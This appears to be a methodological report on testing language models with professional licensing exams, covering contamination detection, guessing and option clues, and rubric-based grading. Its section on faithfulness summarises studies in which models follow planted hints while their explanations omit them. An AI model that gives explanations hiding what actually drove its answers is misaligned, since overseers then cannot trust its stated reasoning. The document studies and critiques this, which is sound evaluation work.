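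Dataset inference would be hard to use on a professional exam. It needs similar questions that the model has certainly not seen for comparison, and the obvious choice, a newer edition, may differ in topics, style or law. Those differences may then look like evidence that the model has seen the older exam. Zarzecki and colleagues also used at least 1,000 texts for the final comparison, far more than one edition of most exams contains. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) recommends treating these two problems separately, because adding questions can help with a small sample but not with an unsuitable comparison group.

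### Comparing exams from before and after the cutoff

Narayanan and Kapoor suspected contamination in GPT-4 because it solved programming problems from before its training cutoff and failed on those from just after. The same comparison can be made between two editions of an exam, using only the model's answers. But a lower score on the new edition may mean either that the model could no longer rely on memory or that the new exam is harder. The lower closed-book scores on the 2025 edition of a Polish medical exam are ambiguous for the same reason.

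Human results on the same two papers can help separate these causes. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old paper and 82% on the new one, while human candidates average 70% and 64%. The model's score fell by 8 points and the candidates' average by 6, so by simple subtraction, difficulty does not explain 2 points of the model's drop.

That subtraction attributes too much of the model's drop to difficulty, because a harder paper lowers scores near the top of the scale by fewer points than scores in the middle. A fairer comparison uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The candidates' odds fell from 2.33 to 1.78, or by about 24%. If the model's odds of 9 had fallen by the same proportion, it would have scored about 87%. By this measure, difficulty explains only about 3 of the 8 points the model lost, leaving about 5 unexplained.

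The best data for this purpose are the *item facilities*, the share of candidates who answered each item correctly. A researcher can select from each paper the items that, say, 60% to 70% of candidates got right, and compare the model's accuracy on the two sets. This assumes the two groups of candidates were equally able, which is not always true. For example, candidates who sit the American bar exam in February do worse than those who sit it in July.

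Human results cannot always show whether a model saw the old edition, because a closed-book model that never saw it may also lose points where the law has changed since its cutoff.

Researchers can avoid differences in question difficulty by testing different models on the same questions. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* does this with 2022 data on coronavirus antibodies, and the same design would suit an exam. It compares a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021 with two versions whose data ended in December 2023. The later versions could have seen the 2022 data, yet they had no consistent advantage and sometimes did worse, so contamination seems unlikely. However, the versions also differ in general ability, so a later one could do better without having seen the data, or worse despite having seen it.

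### Comparing original and reworded questions

If a model depends on the wording it saw in training, rewording the questions should lower its score. According to *LastingBench* (2025), one detection method, PaCoST, compares the model's confidence on original and reworded questions, and another, ConStat, compares its performance on the suspect test and a reference test. Measuring confidence can reveal familiarity even if the model answers both versions correctly. As with MMLU-CF, however, a reworded question may be harder than the original.

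Reddy M and Karmakar's remaining experiment used 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question: a paraphrase, and an indirect version that replaced key names with descriptions. For example, a question about penicillin might refer to "the first antibiotic, discovered in a mould". The average accuracy of the six models was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

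The size of the drop is uncertain. The table of results by subject gives the same 54.5% for the indirect versions but 66.0% for the originals, which makes the drop 11.5 points instead of 7.0. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals, the opposite of what one would expect from memorisation. In law, accuracy fell by 19.8 points, but that is only three or four of about 17 questions per model. The indirect versions also require the model to work out what the description refers to before answering. Reddy M and Karmakar report no check that the new versions were as easy as the originals, so some of the drop probably comes from harder questions.

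Even if the questions are reworded perfectly, 100 are too few to detect a small effect. Suppose that after the rewording a model misses 12 questions it had answered correctly and correctly answers 5 it had missed. Its score falls by 7 points, with a standard error of about 4, so chance could explain the fall. Angulo and colleagues recommend that researchers decide on the changes before they score the model, and publish the scores on both the original and reworded questions with their intervals.

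Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, damaged 100 multiple-choice questions instead of carefully rewording them. In the control condition, one copy of a model passed on each question as completely as it could to a second copy, which answered it. In the noisy condition, one or more copies each deleted part of the question, reworded the rest and added irrelevant text, and a final copy answered from these damaged versions.

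Several models scored higher on damaged questions than on intact ones, though the size of the gain varied widely. Since damage should not improve answers, Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments together led the models to recall the original questions. They conclude that two models with the same score may not deserve equal confidence.

The gains may have explanations other than leaked questions. Several damaged versions may together contain the whole question, and each copy that rewrites the question is given the full text and may emphasise what matters for the answer. The gains could also be due to chance, since the standard error of a score on 100 questions is 4 to 5 points for a model that gets about 70% right, and trying several numbers of copies makes a chance gain more likely. Repeating the test with questions written after the models' release would show whether the gains appear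 without a leak.

### How much to trust a clean result

No current method detects every kind of leak. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) compares five methods on eight benchmarks and four models. The methods often gave conflicting results and had particular trouble with questions that a model had seen during fine-tuning. In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, a thesis on mathematics problems, Mathis (2025) found that no technique reliably separated leaked problems from clean ones, and that combining several made little difference.

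*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as the result of one method with a given level of access, not as proof that the training data were clean. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine what developers, benchmark makers and independent testers disclose about their scores. Only about 5% of the 38 documents in the final count fully described a precaution against directly leaked questions, such as an overlap search or a held-out set. This figure is approximate because the coders often disagreed.

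### How much leakage can add to a score

Even if a researcher knows which questions leaked, the effect on the score depends on how well the model would have done without the leak. Suppose that 30% of the items leaked, that the model answers 95% of these correctly, and that it scores 80% overall. If *c* is its accuracy on the other items, then

0.80 = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × *c*

which gives *c* = (0.80 − 0.285) ÷ 0.70 = 0.736, or about 74%. If the leaked items are otherwise no easier than the rest, leakage added about 6 points.

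The table shows the lowest accuracy on the clean items that is compatible with a given score, assuming the model answers every leaked item correctly.

| Overall score | 10% of items leaked | 30% leaked | 50% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.8% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| 95% | 94.4% | 92.9% | 90.0% |

A model that scores 95% would still get 90% of the clean items right even if half the exam had leaked and it answered every leaked item correctly. Leakage is therefore unlikely to decide whether the best current models pass, but it can easily change which of them ranks first. This calculation understates the benefit of leakage if practice on leaked questions also helps with new ones of the same type, as Spiesberger and colleagues found.

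*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports the effect of deliberately leaking test items to models being fine-tuned to find security flaws in program code. Adding 20% of the test items to the training data raised the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. The gain grew almost in proportion to the share of leaked items. But the models went through the training data ten times, so a question that appears once on an obscure web page would probably have a much smaller effect.

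Removing suspected items from a real test gives a more direct estimate. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* reports signs of leakage for 25.2% of its medical questions in MedGemma 27B and 11.8% in Llama 3.3 70B. Both models were noticeably less accurate on 200 questions without such signs. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty, as with GPT-4's LSAT result.

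Nananukul and Kejriwal made a similar comparison for each of their 12 models. On average, the models answered 88.4% of the questions that they could reconstruct and 81.0% of those that they could not. Their overall average was 82.3%, so the questions they could reconstruct raised it by only 1.3 points. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed the most questions, and a gap of 7.4 points, the average, would raise its score by about 2 points. Some of this gap probably exists because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct. But a model may also have seen questions that it could not reconstruct, and any help from having seen them would be mistaken for skill.

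The study also compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six developers. The larger models reconstructed the questions that only they answered correctly 6.5 percentage points less often than the other questions. If they had scored higher because they had memorized questions, they should have reconstructed these more often.

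## Does a correct answer show correct reasoning?

Even on a question that never leaked, a model can pick the right option without working out the answer. It may guess, rule out the other options, follow a clue in the wording or recognise a familiar type of case. The multiple-choice score is the same in each case, so researchers change the options or read the model's explanations to tell them apart.

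### Guessing and clues

Suppose a candidate knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random among *n* options on the rest. The expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ *n*

On a four-option exam, a candidate who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would be expected to score 0.60 + 0.40 ÷ 4 = 0.70, or 70%. If the candidate can rule out two wrong options on each remaining question, the expected score rises to 80%. Random guessing adds less to high scores. With guessing among all four options, a score of 95% corresponds to knowing about 93% of the answers.

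Weak distractors are easier to eliminate. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* found higher average scores on questions with implausible distractors. The wording can also give the answer away. In a small pilot experiment, Casu and García-García tested items whose correct option was longer than the others or repeated words from the question. These tended to be easier than standard items, though few of the differences were significant.

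Language models can use such clues too. *WiCkeD* (2025) cites earlier work in which some models scored well above chance when shown only the options. It also cites evidence that models favour certain answer letters, but this bias seems to matter less for recent models. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 94 of 100 medical questions correctly with the options in their original order and 98 after a shuffle.

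Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from their medical exam questions to eliminate any clues in them, and had an LLM judge compare each free-text answer with the key. The average accuracy of their 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna did best without options, but judging by their figures, it still fell from about 90% to 66%. The options also made small models look better than they are, since the larger model from each developer led the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and by 13.4 without.

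Random guessing explains only about 6 points of the average fall, because by the formula a score of 82.3% corresponds to knowing 76.4% of the answers. Eliminating wrong options probably explains more, and recognising an answer is also easier than recalling it. But 50.9% is probably lower than the share of answers the models know, because Nananukul and Kejriwal used every question in the three sets, including any that ask "which of the following", and these may have several acceptable answers without the list.

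Two errors can also cancel out. In the first section, a pharmacist had to decide whether to dispense amoxicillin to a patient with a severe penicillin allergy. A candidate might believe that amoxicillin is a sulfa drug and that people allergic to penicillin must avoid sulfa drugs. Both beliefs are false, but together they lead to the correct answer, which is not to dispense the amoxicillin.

Some systems reach high scores without giving any reasons. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent et al., 2026) tested models on 172 questions from Spain's exam for specialist medical training. GPT-6 Luna, run through an OpenAI service that returns only a probability for each option, answered 97.7% correctly. GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, scored 99.4% whether or not it reasoned first. On 52 diagnostic cases, most of them from published case reports, Luna scored 63.5% and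 Sol scored 76.9% with reasoning. These cases were harder in several ways, with rarer diseases and up to 18 options, so the lower scores don't prove that the models had relied on familiar patterns in the exam.

### Replacing the correct option

A model that reasons its way to an answer should still respond correctly when that answer is removed from the options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician's review left 68 questions for which this was the right choice. Six models answered both versions of these questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

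All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, but the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much. The confidence intervals also seem to be based on 74 questions instead of 68, since every endpoint is a multiple of 1/74.

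Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons would score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. That standard is too strict, because questions with "none of the above" as an option are harder for people too. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* reports that virtually all published studies agree on this.

In Klapproth (2025), *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, 128 students answered 30 questions on politics and history. One group had the ordinary questions and got 75% right. The other two had "None of the above" as an option in every question. The group for which it was the correct answer to 10 questions scored 44%, and the group for which it was correct on 20 scored 49%. These scores are 26 to 31 percentage points below the first group's, a drop about as large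 as that of the weaker models in the medical test. The students took the test online without supervision, and both altered versions mixed questions where the new option was right with questions where it was wrong, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of removing the correct answer.

Medical questions have a further problem, because their distractors are often less likely rather than impossible. If the most likely diagnosis is removed from the options, the next most likely one is not clearly wrong. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* explains that the candidate then has to compare each option with every answer that is not on the list. The clinician's check reduces this problem but may not remove it.

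A rough calculation shows how much of the models' losses the extra difficulty could explain. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was the correct answer, a 55% fall in the odds of answering correctly. The same fall in odds would lower DeepSeek-R1's score to 85%, o3-mini's to 91% and Llama's to 66%. DeepSeek-R1 actually scored 83.8%, close to the prediction, so its loss is not evidence of poor reasoning. The other two models scored clearly lower than predicted. The comparison is approximate because the students answered different questions.

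Tam and colleagues made the same change to questions from MMLU and tested 28 models. Accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50% of its original value. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. The losses were much smaller in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and detect that it is missing. Some of the altered questions may have no valid answer, because GPT-4o decided which ones were suitable. They report that GPT-4o agreed with people on 72.4% of a sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. At least one of these figures is wrong, because kappa corrects agreement for chance and so cannot exceed the raw agreement.

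They also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions of this type. When "None of the above" was correct, its accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 28.5% for a copy trained only on ordinary questions. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. So much of the original loss was probably caused by unfamiliarity with the format rather than missing knowledge. But when "None of the above" was a distractor, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, which suggests the model had partly just learned to choose that option more often.

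The title of *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests another reason for such losses. A model that compares the options and picks the best one will choose a wrong answer when the correct option is missing. Newer models still sometimes do this. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, GPT-5.5 chose a wrong option for 12 of 100 questions whose correct option was missing, although the prompt invited it to decline.

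### Removing or swapping the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested six models on questions that pair a short case with a medical image, taken from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and the medical journal JAMA. Several of the tests used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each of these had five options, so random guessing would give 20%. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

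| Change | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Options reordered, without image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| All distractors replaced, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| All distractors replaced, without image | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
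| Image swapped for one that fits a distractor | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

On questions that require an image, GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as random guessing when it wasn't given the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 3.4%, because it often refused to answer, which was the more sensible response.

Without the image, GPT-5 fell to exactly 20%, the chance rate, when all four distractors were replaced with options from other questions. Its correct guesses had therefore depended on the original options. The models may have remembered the questions, many of which are online. They may also have used a clue in the options. Question writers choose distractors that resemble the right answer, so the option that has most in common with the others is often correct. When GPT-5 could see the image, the same replacement raised its score by 25 points because it could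 easily rule out the irrelevant options.

Reordering the options had much smaller effects. Scores rose by eight questions with the image and fell by ten without it, and both changes may be due to chance.

The last test replaced the image with one that made a former distractor the correct answer, and GPT-5's score fell by 32 points. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that models link familiar images to answers instead of interpreting them. They concede that the new images may be harder to read, so separating the two explanations would require doctors' scores on both versions.

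### Three properties of an explanation

An explanation can be good or bad in three separate ways. It is *correct* if its statements are true. It *supports the answer* if the answer follows from those statements. It is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

Suppose a model correctly answers "no" when asked whether a patient with a penicillin allergy can take amoxicillin. The explanation "Amoxicillin is an antibiotic" is correct, but it is no reason to withhold the drug. "Amoxicillin is a sulfa drug, and people allergic to penicillin must avoid sulfa drugs" would support the answer, but it is false. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" is correct and supports the answer. Even this explanation may be unfaithful, for example if the model chose "no" only because that is usually the answer to exam questions that mention an allergy.

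Experts can check the first two properties by reading the explanation. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 207 NEJM image questions to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could process images. They asked it to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. GPT-4V answered 81.6% correctly. Physicians scored 77.8% without reference material and 95.2% with it.

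The physicians then compared GPT-4V's explanations with the official ones and found flaws in 35.5% of the explanations for correct answers. Flaws in describing the image were most common (27.2%), followed by flaws in reasoning (12.4%) and medical knowledge (8.9%). Not every flaw was serious. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease.

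The rate of 35.5% is uncertain because only one physician judged each question. When a second group rejudged 34 questions, agreement was only moderate for the image descriptions. Physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, so the weaker ones may have missed some. However, the nine physicians worked in different specialties, and the questions in some specialties may have produced more flaws.

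A more recent study found better reasoning but not better references. Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5 203 questions from the 2024 exam for American trainees in orthopaedic surgery. It scored 78.3%, while fifth-year trainees averaged 73%. They checked 44 of GPT-5's correct answers against the official explanations. The reasoning fully matched in 42, partly matched in one and did not match in one. But for seven of the 44, GPT-5 cited a source that either could not be found or did not support its claim. It did the same for 22 of 44 wrong answers.

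A single reviewer did all the checking, and with only 44 answers, the 95% interval for the share with fully matching reasoning runs from about 85% to 99%. The reviewer was not supposed to know which answers were correct, but scored the reasoning only for correct ones, so this precaution did little to prevent bias. The two studies also differ too much for a comparison between them to show progress. Jin and colleagues used only questions with images and graded three parts of each explanation, while Singh and Chandrasekhar gave one score to a brief reason.

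A wrong answer can also follow from partly sound reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one such answer from Llama 3.3 70B, as well as a correct answer with flawed reasoning.

A question that asks only for the final diagnosis does not test the earlier steps. A study by Rao and colleagues, reported in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), tested these steps separately. According to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*, all 21 models in the study gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. They did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses earlier in the case.

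### Why grading cannot test the third property

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change something that affects the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. The usual method is to plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

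*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) added a direct hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B," to 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 gave the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. A program searched the explanations for mentions of the hint and may have missed subtle ones.

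Following the hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the answer may well know it. The problem is that the explanation gives medical reasons and leaves out the hint. When the hint was right, all three models scored 99% or 100%. An explanation for one of these answers could be medically correct and fully support the answer, and would then earn full marks. But a grader who sees only the text can't tell whether the model solved the problem or copied the hint.

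Reasoning models mention hints more often in their intermediate steps than in their final answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 academic questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the intermediate steps but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing the information, but a simpler explanation is that the final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the steps. In either case, exam graders can miss these acknowledgements because they usually see only the final answer.

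Young also describes a 2025 Anthropic study that used the same kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Such rates depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In an earlier analysis, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful explanations with ordinary prompts. Some models had systematic biases that their explanations did not mention, and some used clearly illogical shortcuts. Reasoning models gave unfaithful explanations less often than other models, but still gave some.

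*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find good reasons for it. An explanation that gave only those reasons would be incomplete, but the reasons would still have contributed to the answer. Leaving out the hint is therefore weaker evidence against an explanation than it first appears.

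Afolabi and colleagues tried to test the stated reasons directly. They had each model quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blacked out one quoted part at a time and asked again. The answer changed in only about 10% of cases, which they took as a sign that most stated steps did not determine the answer. This is weak evidence, because a sound diagnosis usually rests on several findings, and a doctor who can't see one of them may still reach the same diagnosis from the rest.

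## How is a written explanation or essay graded?

An examiner can check whether a model's explanation is true and whether it supports the answer. To turn these checks into a score, the examiner needs a grading method, and different methods can give the same text quite different scores.

### Four ways of grading

An examiner could read an answer to the pharmacist question from the first section, about amoxicillin and a penicillin allergy, and give it a single grade, say from 1 to 6. Grading by *overall impression* is quick and can reward qualities that nobody thought to list. But a grade of 4 doesn't show what was missing, and the examiner may miss a factual mistake in a fluent answer.

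With *points for each criterion*, the examiner scores the answer separately on each criterion in a rubric. This shows which criteria earned points, but a good idea that the rubric leaves out earns none.

The examiner can also compare the answer with a *reference answer* and estimate how much of the reference it reproduces. This works for any exam with published solutions, but a legal or financial problem may have several good solutions, and the reference usually gives only one.

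Finally, the examiner can read two answers and state a *preference*. Choosing the better one is often easier than scoring either, and public websites rank chatbots by such votes. However, the better answer may still be dangerous, so a preference can't show whether a model would pass. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) add in *PRBench* that such votes are noisy and hard to interpret.

Researchers often combine these methods. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which describes a tool for turning exams into automatic tests, uses "rubric" to mean the official reference answer plus any published criteria. In its experiments, the reference answer mattered more than the criteria. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers have been moving from overall impressions to explicit criteria, which experts usually write in professional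 fields.

### Why counting shared words fails

A cheap way to compare an answer with a reference is to have a program count the words they share. One common measure, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words, the reference has *r* and the answer has *a*, then

score = 2 × *L* ÷ (*r* + *a*)

Identical texts score 1, and texts that share no words score 0. The table applies the formula to two invented answers to the pharmacist question.

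| Text | Words | Longest shared sequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: "No. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so it could trigger a severe allergic reaction." | 13 | | |
| Wrong answer: "Yes. Amoxicillin is not a penicillin, so it could not trigger a severe allergic reaction." | 15 | 12 | 0.86 |
| Right answer: "Do not dispense it. The drug belongs to the class that this patient reacts to." | 15 | 1 | 0.07 |

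In one example of grading by word overlap with a reference answer, a wrong answer that could kill the patient scores twelve times as high as the right one. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) rejects such measures for law exams because sound legal reasoning may share few words with the official solution.

*ExplainCPE* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of a real licensing exam, used both ROUGE-L and human ratings to grade written explanations. Its dataset has more than 7,000 multiple-choice questions for Chinese pharmacists, each with a written explanation. Most came from websites and exercise books, but the 189 test questions and their explanations came from the official 2020 and 2021 exams. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the test questions correctly with the best of several prompts, which was enough to pass. ChatGPT answered 54.5% correctly.

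GPT-4's explanations scored 0.247 on ROUGE-L and ChatGPT's scored 0.216, which makes them look about equally good. Human raters scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria: whether the text was well formed, supported the answer, was factually correct, gave a valid line of reasoning and added new information. The two models tied on form (4.99) and support (4.96), but the raters found a larger difference in factual correctness, where GPT-4 averaged 4.03 and ChatGPT 3.16.

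In one test question, the candidate must pick the anti-nausea drug that a 65-year-old woman having chemotherapy for breast cancer must not take. GPT-4 correctly chose metoclopramide, but explained that the drug is unsuitable for people over 65. According to the official explanation, the reason is her breast cancer. A pharmacist who believed GPT-4's explanation might give the drug to a younger woman with breast cancer.

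### Making a rubric

Suppose a law exam contains this invented question:

> A tenant moved out on 1 March after eight years. State law gives a landlord 30 days to return the deposit or send a list of deductions. A landlord who misses the deadline must return the whole deposit. The law also forbids deductions for normal wear. On 15 April the landlord sent a list that deducts the entire $2,000 for repainting faded walls. Can the tenant recover the deposit? Give reasons. (10 points)

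The official solution is that she can, because the deadline was 31 March and the landlord missed it. It has three key points: the conclusion, the rule about the deadline, and that 15 April was too late. The examiner turns each point into a statement that a grader can mark as true or false of an answer. "Shows good legal reasoning" would not work, because two graders could easily disagree about it. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert tasks, also argues that generic criteria such as "helpfulness" miss what professional work requires.

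Akyürek and colleagues gave the professionals who wrote their rubrics similar rules. Each criterion should check one thing, include all the information a grader needs, and be objective enough that most readers would agree. No two criteria should penalise the same mistake. These rules are hard to follow consistently. In their sample rubric, one criterion on how a bank should handle a shortage of cash requires the answer to name all four listed steps, so an answer that names three earns no credit for that criterion.

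The examiner then assigns a weight to each criterion in the rubric. PRBench first assigns each criterion one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a number within that level. Essential points are worth 8 to 10, important ones 4 to 7 and optional ones 1 to 3, with matching negative weights for faults. Choosing the level first is meant to make the weights more consistent.

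Negative weights are for dangerous or invented claims, such as recommending a fatal dose or citing a court case that never happened. Deducting points for such a claim is better than awarding points for its absence, because a blank page would earn those points.

The examiner also has to decide how to grade a valid argument that the official solution leaves out. In this example, a candidate could ignore the deadline and argue that walls naturally fade over eight years, so the landlord cannot charge for repainting. A rubric taken only from the official solution would give this answer points for its conclusion but none for its reasoning. One remedy is to list both arguments in the rubric and accept either. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, does this for different ways of helping a student. A response succeeds if it meets at least one criterion, because requiring several could favour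 vague answers that touch on everything.

No list can include every valid argument, so graders also need a default rule for the others. The professors' solutions in LEXam sometimes mark a point with "+/−", which means that either position is acceptable if the candidate argues it soundly. For other content that the solution does not mention, Fan and colleagues told human experts not to penalise it if it was legally sound. They told automatic graders to generally penalise it unless they were certain that it was correct and relevant, which is harsher on unusual but valid arguments.

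An examiner should try a rubric on a few sample answers before using it, because even experts rarely get every criterion right the first time. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), reviewers judged that 41.4% of the criteria written by professionals needed improvement.

### Grading an answer

Here are three sample answers to the tenancy question:

> Answer 1: Yes. The landlord had 30 days from 1 March to send his list, but he sent it on 15 April. He has to return the full $2,000. Under section 12 of the Fair Deposits Act, she can also claim double that amount.
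>
> Answer 2: Yes. The landlord has to return the full $2,000 because he did not give the tenant 30 days to repaint the walls herself.
>
> Answer 3: Yes, she can get all $2,000 back. Walls fade in eight years, and the landlord cannot charge for normal wear.

The Fair Deposits Act does not exist. The grader marks each criterion separately:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
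| Concludes that the tenant can recover the full $2,000 | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States the 30-day deadline for the landlord or the ban on charging for normal wear | +3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shows that 15 April was too late, or that fading over eight years is normal wear | +4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Names a statute or court case that does not exist | −3 | Yes | No | No |
| Advises the tenant to do something illegal | −5 | No | No | No |
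| Points | | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Answer 1 solves the problem and earns all ten positive points, then loses three for the invented statute. The sentence sounds plausible, so the grader has to look up the law to notice the error. Answer 2 reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. It mentions 30 days, but as time for the tenant to paint, and no such rule exists. Answer 3 uses the alternative argument and earns all ten points.

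The trial also reveals weaknesses in the rubric. A candidate who writes only "Yes, all of it" gets three points, so the examiner might award them only if the answer also gives a valid reason. Graders may also disagree about whether the imaginary right to repaint in Answer 2 counts as invented law, but the fourth criterion avoids this by requiring a named statute or case.

The weighted score used in PRBench divides the points by the highest possible total:

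*s* = (sum of the weights of all criteria that the answer meets) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Answer 1 scores (3 + 3 + 4 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.70. An answer with more deductions than points has a negative score. Akyürek and colleagues average the scores over all questions and raise the average to zero if it is negative, so a negative score on one question can cancel points earned on others. An examiner can prevent this by setting the minimum score for each question at zero.

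They use a second formula to compare models on one kind of criterion, such as accuracy or the disclosure of risks, because the first formula does not work when a question has only negative criteria of that kind. It measures how far an answer is above the worst possible result, as a share of the range from worst to best. In the tenancy question the worst result is −8 and the best is 10, so Answer 1, with 7 points, scores (7 + 8) ÷ (10 + 8) = 0.83. But a blank page would score 8 ÷ 18 = 0.44, so these scores can't be compared with a pass mark.

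### Grading by people

Careful human grading uses examiners who are qualified in the subject and, ideally, have graded the exam before. They first grade some practice answers and discuss any differences in their grades. They should not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer, because a grader who expects a model to fail may look harder for mistakes. Headings and bullet points can also reveal which answers are the model's, so the researcher should put all the answers in the same plain format.

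Mixing in scripts by human candidates makes authorship harder to guess. It also lets examiners check their standard. If a script that earned 6 points in the real exam now gets 4, they are being too strict. But it is hard to disguise which answers came from humans and which from models. Fan and colleagues gave up on comparing model answers with human ones, partly because law students write briefly under time pressure and models do not. Limiting the length of the models' answers would reduce this difference.

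Two examiners should then grade every answer independently and record their grades before discussing them. The two authors who graded GPT-4's bar exam essays worked together, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed. The researcher also needs to set a rule for disputes in advance. For example, if two grades on a ten-point scale differ by no more than two points, the answer gets their average. If they differ by more, a third examiner grades it without seeing the others' grades, and the answer gets the average of the two closest grades. An answer graded 4 and 7, and then 6 by the third examiner, would get 6.5.

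Fan and colleagues followed part of this procedure. Three of the study's co-authors, all lawyers with Swiss master's degrees, independently graded the same 50 model answers from 0 to 10. They graded blind, using a page of instructions and the professors' solutions. Their grades differed by 1.95 points on average. If the pass mark were 5, an answer that one of them passed with a 6 could easily get a failing grade from another. Part of the difference may arise because the 50 questions covered 32 areas of law, and few lawyers know them all well.

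### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The share of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some of them even if they graded at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict.

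Suppose two examiners grade 100 answers, and each passes 70. They both pass 60 and both fail 20, and each passes 10 that the other fails. They agree on 80 answers, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.80. If each had passed 70% at random, both would have passed an answer with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both would have failed it with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. So *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.58, and

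κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The examiners achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

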